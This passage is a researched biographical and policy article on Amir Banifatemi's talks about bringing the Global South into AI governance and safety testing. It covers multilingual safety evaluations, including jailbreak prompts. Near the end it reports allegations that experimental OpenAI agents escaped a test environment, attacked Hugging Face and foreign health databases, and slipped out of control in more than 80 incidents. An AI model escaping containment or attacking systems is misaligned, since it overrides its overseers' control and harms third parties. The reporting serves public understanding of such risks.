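# Amir Banifatemi's public talks on inclusive global AI governance

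## Who Amir Banifatemi is and where he has spoken

Amir Banifatemi is the Chief Responsible AI Officer of Cognizant, a US company that builds and runs software for other businesses. He was previously an executive at XPRIZE, a foundation that offers large cash prizes for solving technical problems, and he co-founded the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference on using AI for development. In his public talks he argues that developing countries should take part in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. He also wants AI systems tested where people use them and safety to count in business decisions. Speakers at these events usually call the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific the Global South, though some prefer "global majority".

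None of his posts lets him make binding rules outside his own company. He works through expert groups, conference panels and corporate policy, so where he spoke, and how much of the record survives, matter more than they would for a minister or a regulator.

### Career

Banifatemi began his career at the European Space Agency, according to his OECD profile, *Amir Banifatemi*. He then held executive positions at Airbus, the Paris public hospital system and the European Commission's information society and media division. He studied electrical engineering and biomedical sciences at Compiègne and earned an MBA at HEC Paris. He has also managed two venture capital funds and helped form more than ten startups.

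At XPRIZE he led the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition for teams that could show people and AI systems working together on large social problems. When Inverse covered the contest in *Can A.I. Fix the World's Biggest Problems* (2018), three new teams had just joined, one working on education, one on malaria, and one on warning the public within seconds of a disaster. The organisers gave out milestone awards during the competition. At one award session, *AI XPRIZE Milestone award* (2017), Banifatemi, Khalaf and McGregor went over the ten leading entries before the top two teams presented their work to machine learning researchers.

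During the same years he co-founded AI Commons. Leonardo/ISAST's *Amir Banifatemi*, a biography from an arts and science society, describes it as a collective he created with leading researchers to promote AI "as a utility for public empowerment". "Utility" here presumably means a service like water or electricity, which a household can use without owning the plant.

Accounts of who founded the AI for Good summit differ. Banifatemi calls himself "a founder of this journey" in *Building trustworthy AI together* (2025), an article on Cognizant's website, while the World Economic Forum credits him with "contributing to the establishment" of the summit. AI Expo Africa's press release *AI for Good Global Summit founder Stephen Ibaraki confirmed* (2021) names Ibaraki, a venture capitalist, as founder. In *AI for Good Brain Trust*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that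 runs the event, lists Banifatemi as a co-founder of the wider AI for Good movement and two other men as co-creator and co-founder. The evidence therefore supports little more than calling him "one of the founders".

Banifatemi now runs responsible AI at Cognizant. According to the ITU, he designs the company's internal frameworks and keeps them in line with outside ones, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. He also sits on two OECD expert groups, one on AI futures and the other on trustworthy AI investment. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that advises governments on economic policy. Leonardo/ISAST lists him as co-chair of the responsible AI working group at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body with close ties to the OECD.

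These posts put him close to people who draft standards and policy guidance. Most of the posts are in institutions that rich countries set up and fund. That doesn't count against his arguments about the Global South, but he makes them as an ally with access rather than as a delegate from any developing country.

### The forums

Three conferences come up repeatedly in discussions of global AI governance, and they differ a good deal in who controls the stage.

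The AI for Good Global Summit first met in Geneva in 2017. ITU organises it with more than 50 other UN bodies, and the Swiss government co-convenes it. Banifatemi says the 2025 edition drew over 12,000 people from governments, universities, companies and civil society. Much of the week is spent in half-day workshops on technical standards, which are agreed and usually voluntary specifications for checking a product or an organisation. Banifatemi is a member of the Brain Trust, an advisory panel that helps ITU find sessions and partners.

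The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every year since 2018, combines a trade fair with diplomacy. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAICA 2026 calls for papers from AI researchers worldwide* (2026) describes it as one of the largest industry events in AI. Its diplomatic role has grown. The organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name in 2024, according to Yuan's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025). China's premier, Li Qiang, attended that year and again in 2025, when he proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, later known as WAICO, at the opening ceremony.

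Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap by a Beijing AI safety organisation, best describes how WAIC is organised. A main forum backed by several ministries follows the opening ceremony. In 2025 there were also two plenary sessions, one on scientific frontiers and one on development and safety, and more than 100 smaller forums, of which Concordia AI counted 16 on safety and governance. Officials from over 30 countries and international organisations held a ministerial meeting alongside the forums.

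Attendance figures for WAIC vary by source and by what is counted. China Daily's *Who they are* (2025) reported more than 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions in 2025, including 12 winners of the Turing Award, the Fields Medal or the Nobel Prize. Sixth Tone's *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight* reported around 1,200 representatives from 30 countries and over 800 exhibitors. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) announced a keynote by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and a talk by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the UN's work on AI governance.

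The India AI Impact Summit belongs to a different series, the government-hosted AI summits that started in the United Kingdom in 2023. Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, place it fourth, after meetings in the UK, South Korea and France. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised it in New Delhi in February 2026, and it was the first of these summits held in the Global South (Digital Watch, *India to host first global AI summit in the Global South*, 2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) put attendance in the hundreds of thousands, with representatives of more than 100 countries, and noted a shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

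### What he meant by access in 2018 and 2019

Very little of what Banifatemi said on stage in his XPRIZE years survives. The remaining sources are mostly one- or two-line biographies under a photograph, and their wording is similar enough to suggest that he supplied it himself. He "advocates democratic access to innovation for all", according to the programme for *Building Trust in AI* (2018) from Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator. The same sentence appears on his speaker page for a French economics forum that year, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Amir Banifatemi*. Falling Walls' *Amir Banifatemi*, an undated page from a Berlin science foundation, describes the Geneva summit as an attempt at "universal access to the benefits of AI".

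The Stanford event, which XPRIZE hosted jointly with the incubator on 11 June 2018, helps explain these phrases. Banifatemi was one of the organising hosts, and the subject was how to build human rights into AI from the design stage. In describing the AI XPRIZE, the hosts promised that the teams' solutions would enrich the tools and data sets available to innovators everywhere. Access in this sense means that a competition pays for useful systems, some of what the teams make becomes available to others, and people who could not have built it themselves get to use it.

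The highlighted speakers included the UN human rights chief, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, and Sam Altman, then co-chairman of OpenAI. Most of the others worked for American companies, universities and nonprofits, and none represented an institution in a developing country. It would be unfair to read much into one guest list from an event in California. But in 2018 a person could believe that everyone should benefit from AI without believing that everyone should help set its rules, and nothing that survives from Banifatemi's talks of that period goes as far as calling for everyone to help set them.

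His fullest statement from these years is *AI for Good via Machine Learning Challenges* (Banifatemi, 2019), the abstract of a workshop talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He argues that work on sustainability, education, health or financial inclusion can advance the science and do some good at once, but that most research that such problems could motivate still uses industrial or toy tasks as benchmarks. He proposes competitions as a "shaping reward" for academia. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a programmer gives a system small extra rewards on the way to a distant goal so that it learns faster. By this analogy, a prize does the same for a research field whose ordinary rewards, mostly publications, do not depend on whether anyone outside the field benefits.

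The abstract's second idea, about how to judge contests, has held up better. A machine learning contest normally ranks its entries by a number, such as the share of images a program labels correctly. Banifatemi proposed also judging entries by more qualitative notions of "good", and building coalitions of domain experts to develop and guide the contests. The abstract does not include a method for scoring entries this way or for settling disagreements between experts about what counts as good. But Banifatemi continued to doubt single scores. Six years later he wrote that evaluation, the testing of AI systems for what they can do and what harm they may cause, has to go beyond performance metrics. Having outside experts help define success also naturally raises the question of which experts to include and where they should come from.

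Not all of Banifatemi's talks in these years were about AI governance. At Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2018, he promoted a $10 million prize for robotic avatars, and he told Business Review (2018) that within three years people would be able to use them to travel the world in seconds.

### The record of his appearances

Banifatemi's appearances related to global governance fall into two clusters, more than five years apart. The early cluster also includes a biography in ITU's list for the 2018 AI for Good summit, which identifies him as "AI Lead, XPRIZE" but lists no session for him.

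The later group of talks begins in Geneva in July 2025. *Join Cognizant at the AI for Good Summit* (2025), his employer's guide to the summit, lists him as a speaker at two sessions, one on learning and work in 2035 and one on standards for media authenticity. His own article, from two weeks after the summit, covers the first session but not the second, and also describes a dialogue on AI testing. Because it is a company blog post by a participant, it is good evidence of what he wanted to be known for saying but weaker evidence of what happened at the events.

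Banifatemi's best-documented talk was in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South, where he argued for bringing those countries into safety work. Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Global Partnership Network 2026 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the date and lists the organisers, among them the Global Center on AI Governance, Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI in India. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* has the transcript. The other speakers included Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's office for digital technologies, Natasha Crampton, whose job at Microsoft is equivalent to Banifatemi's, and Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. The speaker list on the Digital Watch page misspells Masakhane, the African language research community,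 so individual words in the transcript may be unreliable.

| Date | Event | Session and role | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva | No session given | Speaker biography (ITU) |
| 11 June 2018 | Building Trust in AI, Stanford University | Organising host | Programme (Stanford GDPi) |
| 2018 | Rencontres Économiques, France | Speaker, no session given | Speaker page (Les Rencontres Économiques) |
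| 2019 | NeurIPS, workshop on machine learning competitions | Speaker, on AI for Good contests | Abstract (Banifatemi) |
| July 2025 | AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva | Participant, Open Dialogue for Trustworthy AI Testing | His own account |
| 9 July 2025 | AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva | Speaker, AI futures: learning and work in 2035 | Programme entry (Cognizant) and his own account |
| 11 July 2025 | AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva | Speaker, Trust in Media | Programme entry only (Cognizant) |
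| 20 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Speaker, launch of the Global South network | Transcript (Digital Watch) |

WAIC is not in the table because web searches in English and Chinese found no session, video or press report of Banifatemi speaking there in any year from 2018 to 2026. His name is not in the Shanghai government's index of expert remarks from the 2025 conference, *AI Insights from Experts* (2025). Concordia AI's account of that year's main forum and plenaries also does not list him among the foreign speakers it names, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Eric Schmidt. However, the searches did not cover nine years of programmes line by line, and a short panel appearance at a conference with more than 100 side forums could easily leave no trace online.

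Sixth Tone reported that companies at WAIC 2025 were supporting the "AI for Good" initiative, a phrase Banifatemi helped to spread, and the Chinese hosts talked a great deal about the Global South. Neither fact is evidence that he was in Shanghai or of what he would have said there.

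## His case for bringing the Global South into AI safety

Banifatemi made his fullest public argument about the Global South in about five minutes at the New Delhi launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a founding partner, describes the network as a civil society initiative of fifteen organisations from Africa, India and Latin America. That description is a little loose, since the members include Cognizant AI Lab and the New York-based Collective Intelligence Project. AI Commons, a collective Banifatemi co-founded, is also a member, so he had two connections to the network he was helping to launch.

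Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, chaired the session and asked him what would have to change, inside companies or around them, for careful local testing to become standard industry practice. The Digital Watch transcript garbles parts of his reply, but the order of his points is clear enough.

### Why he thinks harm goes uncorrected

Banifatemi started with the word "safety", which he said has no clear meaning. An evaluator who doesn't know what counts as safe can't know what to test or fix. A bank and a clinic might both ask for a safe chatbot, but the bank might be worried about fraud and the clinic about missed symptoms.

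He then turned to what happens to a model after its release. Companies rarely deploy a model by itself. They build it into an application, and the application, infrastructure, network and data all differ from place to place. A laboratory can therefore test the model thoroughly and still learn little about the finished system. Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN had made a similar point about uniform technical standards earlier in the session.

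Banifatemi said that the people who build such systems have no awareness of the settings in which problems occur. He called this a "lack of imagination", though what he described sounds more like ignorance. Builders have not seen how these problems arise or how likely they are, and the people who have seen them aren't on the teams that work on safety. He argued that training more people in the Global South would not be enough, and that companies would also have to bring them into the work. He added that unsafe AI carries no penalty, so companies have little financial reason to include them.

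The most distinctive part of his argument is that rich countries correct AI failures faster because they have the rule of law and an active civil society. These mechanisms do not exist in most of the Global South, he said, so corrections come late and the harm compounds in the meantime. (The transcript puts the "latency issue" in the Global North, but the rest of the passage only makes sense if he meant the South.) For example, a faulty service that gains users every month does more than twelve times as much harm if the fix takes a year instead of a month.

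The claim is too broad as he stated it. The network he was launching consists largely of active civil society groups from those same countries, and another panellist, Chenai Chair of Masakhane's African language hub, mentioned cases of underpaid content moderators exposed in Kenya. It is plausible that most users in poorer countries wait longer for a remedy and find it harder to get one, and this weaker claim is enough for his argument, though he gave no figures for it.

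This is the background to his remark that "rhythms are not exportable". The rest of the sentence is unclear, but he seems to mean that how quickly a country notices and corrects a harm depends on its own institutions. A software company may fix its product every month in response to complaints from American customers, but sending those fixes to Malawi doesn't help much if no complaints arrive from there. Each country needs its own way of collecting complaints, at a pace that its clinics, regulators and developers can keep up with.

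### The "thrown away water" example

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who comes from Malawi, gave the session the example of an AI service that sends advice to pregnant women. If a woman tells the service that her waters have broken, it should refer her to a health facility. But developers have benchmarked most of these models in English, and the literal English translation of the local phrase is "I have thrown away water". The model misses the emergency unless its developers trained it to understand the phrase.

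The example fits two of Banifatemi's steps. The same model might respond correctly to an English speaker, so the danger comes from using it in a Malawian maternity service. A local midwife, the sort of missing talent he had in mind, would probably have caught the mistake before launch.

The example fits his opening claim less well. Nobody on the panel would have disputed that the woman was in danger or that a safe service should refer her. The builders lacked a fact about her language, and they could have lacked it even with a perfect definition of safety. Sibande herself treated the definition of harm as a separate matter, involving social norms, religion and politics.

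Sibande's example is hypothetical, so it cannot show how long the fault would have lasted and does not prove Banifatemi's point about slow feedback. But a woman who reaches hospital late is unlikely to blame a chatbot's translation, and her nurse may not know that she used one. The fault could then go unnoticed for years, as Banifatemi fears.

### Safety tests in other languages

Government AI institutes have tested whether models are less safe in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their joint test of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Another model judged whether each answer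 was acceptable, and human annotators checked its judgments.

On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were generally lower in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English rate. Both models performed worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered these acceptably only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a developer's choice of model can matter a great deal.

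The automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often by passing an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. Vij and colleagues also found literal translation inadequate and recommend adapting prompts to each culture, which applies Sibande's point to testing. However, the judge did worst in Japanese, where it disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers, so weak safety outside English can't be equated with weak safety in the Global South. On privacy, the English answers were less acceptable than those in other languages. The results also come from single runs, few annotators and models that are now old.

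*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller test with a similar result. Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. They left out the copyright requests, which turned out to measure ability instead of safety. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the remaining 75 prompts in English and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. Software did both the translating and the marking, so the weaknesses that Vij and colleagues found in both apply here too. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. The gap between English and the other languages is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

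Both tests mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so neither covers the kind of failure Sibande described, in which a service misunderstood something innocent a woman said. Chair also pointed out that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently, so a good result in standard Kiswahili may not show much about how well a model works in either city.

### Incident reporting and his other remedies

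Banifatemi wants evaluation tools for deployed systems as well as for models. He wants the tools to be open source or free to use, and he wants people in the Global South to help build and own them. He emphasized incident reporting, which he called "a huge opportunity." Reports show what goes wrong as a project grows from a pilot to full use, and they can expose causes that nobody thought to test for, such as poor control of data access or a lack of regulation.

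Aviation and computer security have long kept records of this kind. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a free AI Incident Database that records harms and near harms for the same purpose. The OECD also runs its own monitor, which showed about 13,664 AI incidents and hazards in late February 2026. But the monitor draws on news articles, and a missed referral in rural Malawi is unlikely to make the news. Its count will therefore tend to be low where there are few journalists, however much harm occurs.

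This is a difficulty for Banifatemi. Incident reporting is supposed to make up for weak courts and a weak civil society, but somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and file a report, and somebody else has to act on it. In rich countries, much of that work falls to the institutions he says are missing. A more practical version might make whoever operates the system responsible for finding harm. With a clinic's cooperation, a maternity service could compare its chat logs with clinic records every month and look for emergencies it failed to flag, without needing a court.

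### What Cognizant and the network have delivered

At the end of the session, Aneja asked each panellist for one concrete step. Banifatemi answered that Cognizant's two labs, in Bangalore and San Francisco, were already working on safety evaluations, mostly on incident reporting, and had made the work "culturally contextual". He hoped they would provide open-source evaluation tools to the public and all partners. Cognizant (2025) had announced the Bangalore lab and a design studio only ten weeks earlier. Its stated plans for the lab and studio covered multi-agent systems for business and automated decisions as well as responsible AI.

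There is little public sign of the tools so far. In August 2026 the lab's web page, Cognizant's *Bridging AI Research with Applied Systems*, advertised more than 20 open-source tools. It named Neuro San, for building systems of several AI agents, and TerraLingua, for studying how such agents behave. It also promoted a monitoring platform, Neuro AI Trust. It did not mention a tool for incident reporting or for any particular language or culture. One may exist under another name, or only partners may have it, but then the public can't easily find it.

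The network has announced a good deal more than it has finished. Aneja promised five projects within a year:

- benchmarks for multilingual AI
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support an incident database
- work on public procurement
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on labour markets
- tests of AI in health information systems

Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (May 2026) announced a Global South AI Safety Report that is meant to catalogue harms and the gaps in existing safety frameworks. The first edition should appear before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Aneja also co-leads a Global Network Initiative working group whose topics include incident reporting. None of these announcements describes a system that a clinic in Malawi could send a report to today.

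### Thigo on power, Crampton on scale

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, spoke before the panel and argued that better tools alone would not be enough. He said that benchmarks are not neutral, and that a handful of institutions should not decide which harms to measure or what safe performance means. He listed practical shortages, such as computing power and people trained in red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), but his central point was that "governance is about power". He also asked for a Global South safety report, which the network has since taken up.

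Thigo supported his case by saying that Kenya is the only Global South member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. He is right unless the Global South includes Singapore, a rich country that belongs to the G77, the UN's bloc of developing countries. India is not a member, although Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras seemed to assume on stage that it was.

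Natasha Crampton of Microsoft wants tests like Samiksha, a community-led project in which Microsoft Research took part, to be run continuously for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) show how far off that goal is in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. Between June and August 2025, they tested three models on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Five Indian civil society organisations advised on what people ask and what a good answer looks like, and fifteen paid native speakers wrote the questions and rated the answers.

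That is five people per language. At the same ratio, one round of testing on health alone would need at least 10,000 people to cover the 2,000 or more African languages that the chair mentioned. Pay may not be the main obstacle, since the workers earned 10 to 20 rupees per task. Finding partners could be harder, because civil society organisations often lack the resources to take part intensively, as Hamna and colleagues note. Automated judges are cheaper, but in this study their scores clustered together and they were less sensitive than people to nuances of language.

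Crampton said Microsoft would invest $50 billion in infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade and honour the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, which India's IT minister had unveiled at the summit's opening, according to Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026). Under the commitments, AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* supports the commitments but calls for stronger implementation.

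The three would probably respond differently to Sibande's maternity service. Crampton would look for a way to run thousands of such tests affordably. Banifatemi would want the developer to learn of the missed emergency quickly. Thigo would ask whether an African institution could decide for itself that this was a safety matter, run the test and publish the result.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on Thigo's side. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and each member's role in the international network's three published joint tests. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran those tasks and supplied the scoring. No document shows Kenya running a model in any of the three tests. In the African projects, teams that designed their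 own evaluation but relied on outsiders for computing or model access achieved partial independence at most.

Money explains less of this than one might expect. Canada is wealthy but has no documented model runs either. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries needed only one consumer-grade graphics processor, but African institutions did not design the evaluation or carry out the analysis. So Microsoft's $50 billion would not necessarily change who decides what to test.

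But Adan and colleagues count the ability to run tests as part of independence, so their finding partly follows from that definition, as they acknowledge. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya chose its role. The main limitation is that the study measures control, and more control does not necessarily make products safer. It might, since automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable for Telugu and Hindi, spoken in India, which had no seat in the network, and for Kiswahili, spoken in Kenya, which had no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues are careful not to claim that the lack of control caused the unreliable scoring.

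A fairer test of Thigo's view would give a Kenyan team full access to a model and let it set its own tasks and scoring, while a lead institute tested the same model in Kiswahili with its usual methods. If the Kenyan team found serious harms that the institute missed, and those harms later turned up in use, the result would favor Thigo's view. If both found the same faults, the shortage would look more like one of capacity, as Crampton holds. Testing Banifatemi's view would require measuring the time from a first harm to its correction, then comparing it across countries and before and after a reporting system starts. Nobody on the panel had such figures. Cognizant, which by Banifatemi's account helps many companies and governments deploy AI systems, is better placed than most to collect them.

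## His views on standards, testing and the cost of safety

After attending the July 2025 AI for Good summit, Banifatemi wrote in his Cognizant article that many regions lack the tools to test and monitor AI safely, that standards vary widely, and that companies treat testing as a milestone when it should continue for as long as a system is in use. These criticisms came out of a dialogue with experts from the OECD, the Oxford Martin School and UC Berkeley, so they may not all be his own. He concluded that trust depends on shared evaluation frameworks that people test in context and revise over time.

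Seven months later, in New Delhi, he gave a reason why companies don't work this way, which is that unsafe AI costs them nothing.

### How continuous monitoring would work

Banifatemi wrote *Agile AI governance* (2026) with Karla Yee Amezaga, who works on AI governance at the World Economic Forum. The Forum published the article for its Davos meeting. They argue that the most serious operational risks appear well after launch, as systems change or interact with other systems, so a periodic audit will miss them. For example, a company's product can behave differently after a supplier updates the underlying model, even if the company has changed nothing itself.

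Under their proposal, software would monitor a system in use and flag anything unusual, and automated red-teaming would continue after launch. The safeguards would respond to what the software finds, for instance by filtering content more strictly or cutting off access to some data. National observatories would combine test results and incident reports from different sectors. Regulatory duties could also change when observed effects pass a threshold set in advance, as happens in public health surveillance.

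Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications (the example is not theirs). The software might compare refusal rates for men and women every day. If the gap widened after a model update, it would alert the staff, who could send doubtful cases to a loan officer and report the incident. With only an annual audit, the same fault could go undetected for most of a year.

The article does not explain who would set the thresholds, who outside the company would see the alerts, or what would happen to a firm that ignored them. Its main national example, Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, runs tests in structured cycles, which is closer to frequent auditing than constant monitoring. Monitoring software also tends to miss faults it wasn't set up to detect. If a maternity chatbot takes "I have thrown away water" literally, it will probably give a polite, fluent answer that looks normal. Local people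 are therefore still needed to decide what counts as a failure.

### Shared standards and local settings

The two outside frameworks that Banifatemi follows at Cognizant already treat risk as something to check continually. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets up a management system for AI, with a written policy, clear responsibilities, regular assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and continual improvement. An outside auditor can certify the system. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no certificate. It divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (understand the system's setting and whom it could affect), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to act on, and act).

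Neither document sets a limit on how many emergencies a medical chatbot may miss. A firm can follow the procedure carefully and still sell a poor product, though it should at least have records of what it checked.

Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN doubted that technical standards could solve the problem. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he said in New Delhi that a one-size-fits-all standard would not be sensitive to context. He expected some AI to move from a few huge models towards smaller ones tailored to their settings, which would make safety a fuzzier question and require evidence from the field. Banifatemi accepts much of this, but he and Yee Amezaga also want shared testing protocols. Without them, they argue, companies working across borders face "a compliance maze" and governments may overlook risks.

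The best way to reconcile the two positions is to share the procedure and leave the content of the tests to each country. Every country could require the developer of a maternity service to test it with local speakers, count the missed emergencies and report them in the same format. In Malawi, midwives would write the test phrases and decide which ones call for a referral. Banifatemi does not spell this out, but it fits his Geneva phrase about shared frameworks "tested in context". But a 2% failure rate in Malawi and a 2% rate in India would come from different tests, so a buyer could not compare them directly.

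A similar division already exists in media authenticity. The day-long Geneva workshop where he was due to speak covered standards for AI-generated content and transparency in digital media, according to Cognizant's programme. A session the day before dealt with applying standards for verifying media. One common technique attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, and another hides a watermark in the content. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that OpenAI uses both. Since August 2026, EU law has required AI providers to put machine-readable marks on generated content, but it leaves them some choice of technique.

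### Why a company might skip a test

"There is no penalty of not being safe," Banifatemi said in New Delhi. He argued that companies will not pay enough attention to safety until a strong mandate makes it a cost, and that safety work won't happen if it isn't in the financial plan. His earlier article for the World Economic Forum, *Beyond efficiency* (2025), describes the pressure on executives from expensive labour, relentless efficiency targets and impatient shareholders. Such pressure makes it easy to cut a test that delays a launch and brings in no revenue.

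The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Banifatemi. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and removes a 5% chance of $10 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000, so running the test leaves society $300,000 better off on average. A firm that bears none of the harm saves money by skipping the test, but one that bears half would face an expected loss of $250,000 without it, so it runs the test. Testing saves the firm money on average only if it bears more than 40% of the harm.

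The size of the penalty needed also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a court can penalise the firm only after an accident, and only one accident in ten leads to a penalty. The firm then has a 0.5% chance of paying, and the penalty would have to be at least $40 million to make the test worthwhile. If the law requires the test itself and inspectors catch one omission in ten, a fine of $2 million is enough, because inspectors don't have to wait for an accident. This supports Banifatemi's call for a mandate, at least where accidents are rare or hard to trace.

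His claim leaves out market penalties. A company can lose customers over an unsafe product, and he and Yee Amezaga write that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer delays and expand high-risk uses faster, though they cite no study. If this is true, some companies have a reason to pay for safety without a mandate. But market pressure works best when the person harmed is the customer and knows what went wrong, which is unlikely in the maternity example.

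### The EU's fines

The claim, taken literally, was wrong when he made it in February 2026. The EU's AI Act already banned eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* lists the highest fine for these as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But few of the failures that worry Banifatemi are banned practices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows how much of the law is still to come.

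| Fines possible from | What the rules cover | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Eight banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | €35 million or 7% |
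| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | €15 million or 3% |

The EU postponed the last two dates through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did so partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Anyone who wants both a mandate and agreed standards may therefore have to wait for the standards before the mandate takes effect. Until December 2027, a company that uses AI to sort job applications faces little risk of a fine under the Act's high-risk rules, though laws on discrimination and data protection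 still apply to it.

The Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The EU's AI Office began enforcement on 24 August by sending model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The possible fines are large, but nobody knows how likely a company is to pay one.

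The Act also does little for the people Banifatemi spoke about in New Delhi. It covers foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if organisations in the EU use the output. It would not normally cover a service built for Malawi and used only there.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made an argument close to Banifatemi's when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. He relies on general state laws against unfair business practices and public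 nuisances, so a company can face penalties for unsafe AI even without an AI-specific law.

The fines he seeks may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint names two OpenAI entities and refers to more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the fines would total $400,000. If it counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost much more. Florida's suit over ChatGPT asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT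 public safety risks* (2026).

California has yet to prove its allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards.

The suit weakens the claim that unsafe AI carries no penalty, but it supports Banifatemi's view that strong legal institutions speed up correction. Bonta sued four months after the attack. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding health information, but he is suing on behalf of the people of California, not the patients in those databases.

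The case also shows a gap in Banifatemi's proposals. "We should not slow down research," he said in the World Economic Forum's *AI* (2023), which put his remarks under a heading on the need for careful control of model releases. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. Controls that begin at release would have come too late, as would monitoring that begins when a customer starts using the product.

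### Combining flexible rules with a mandate

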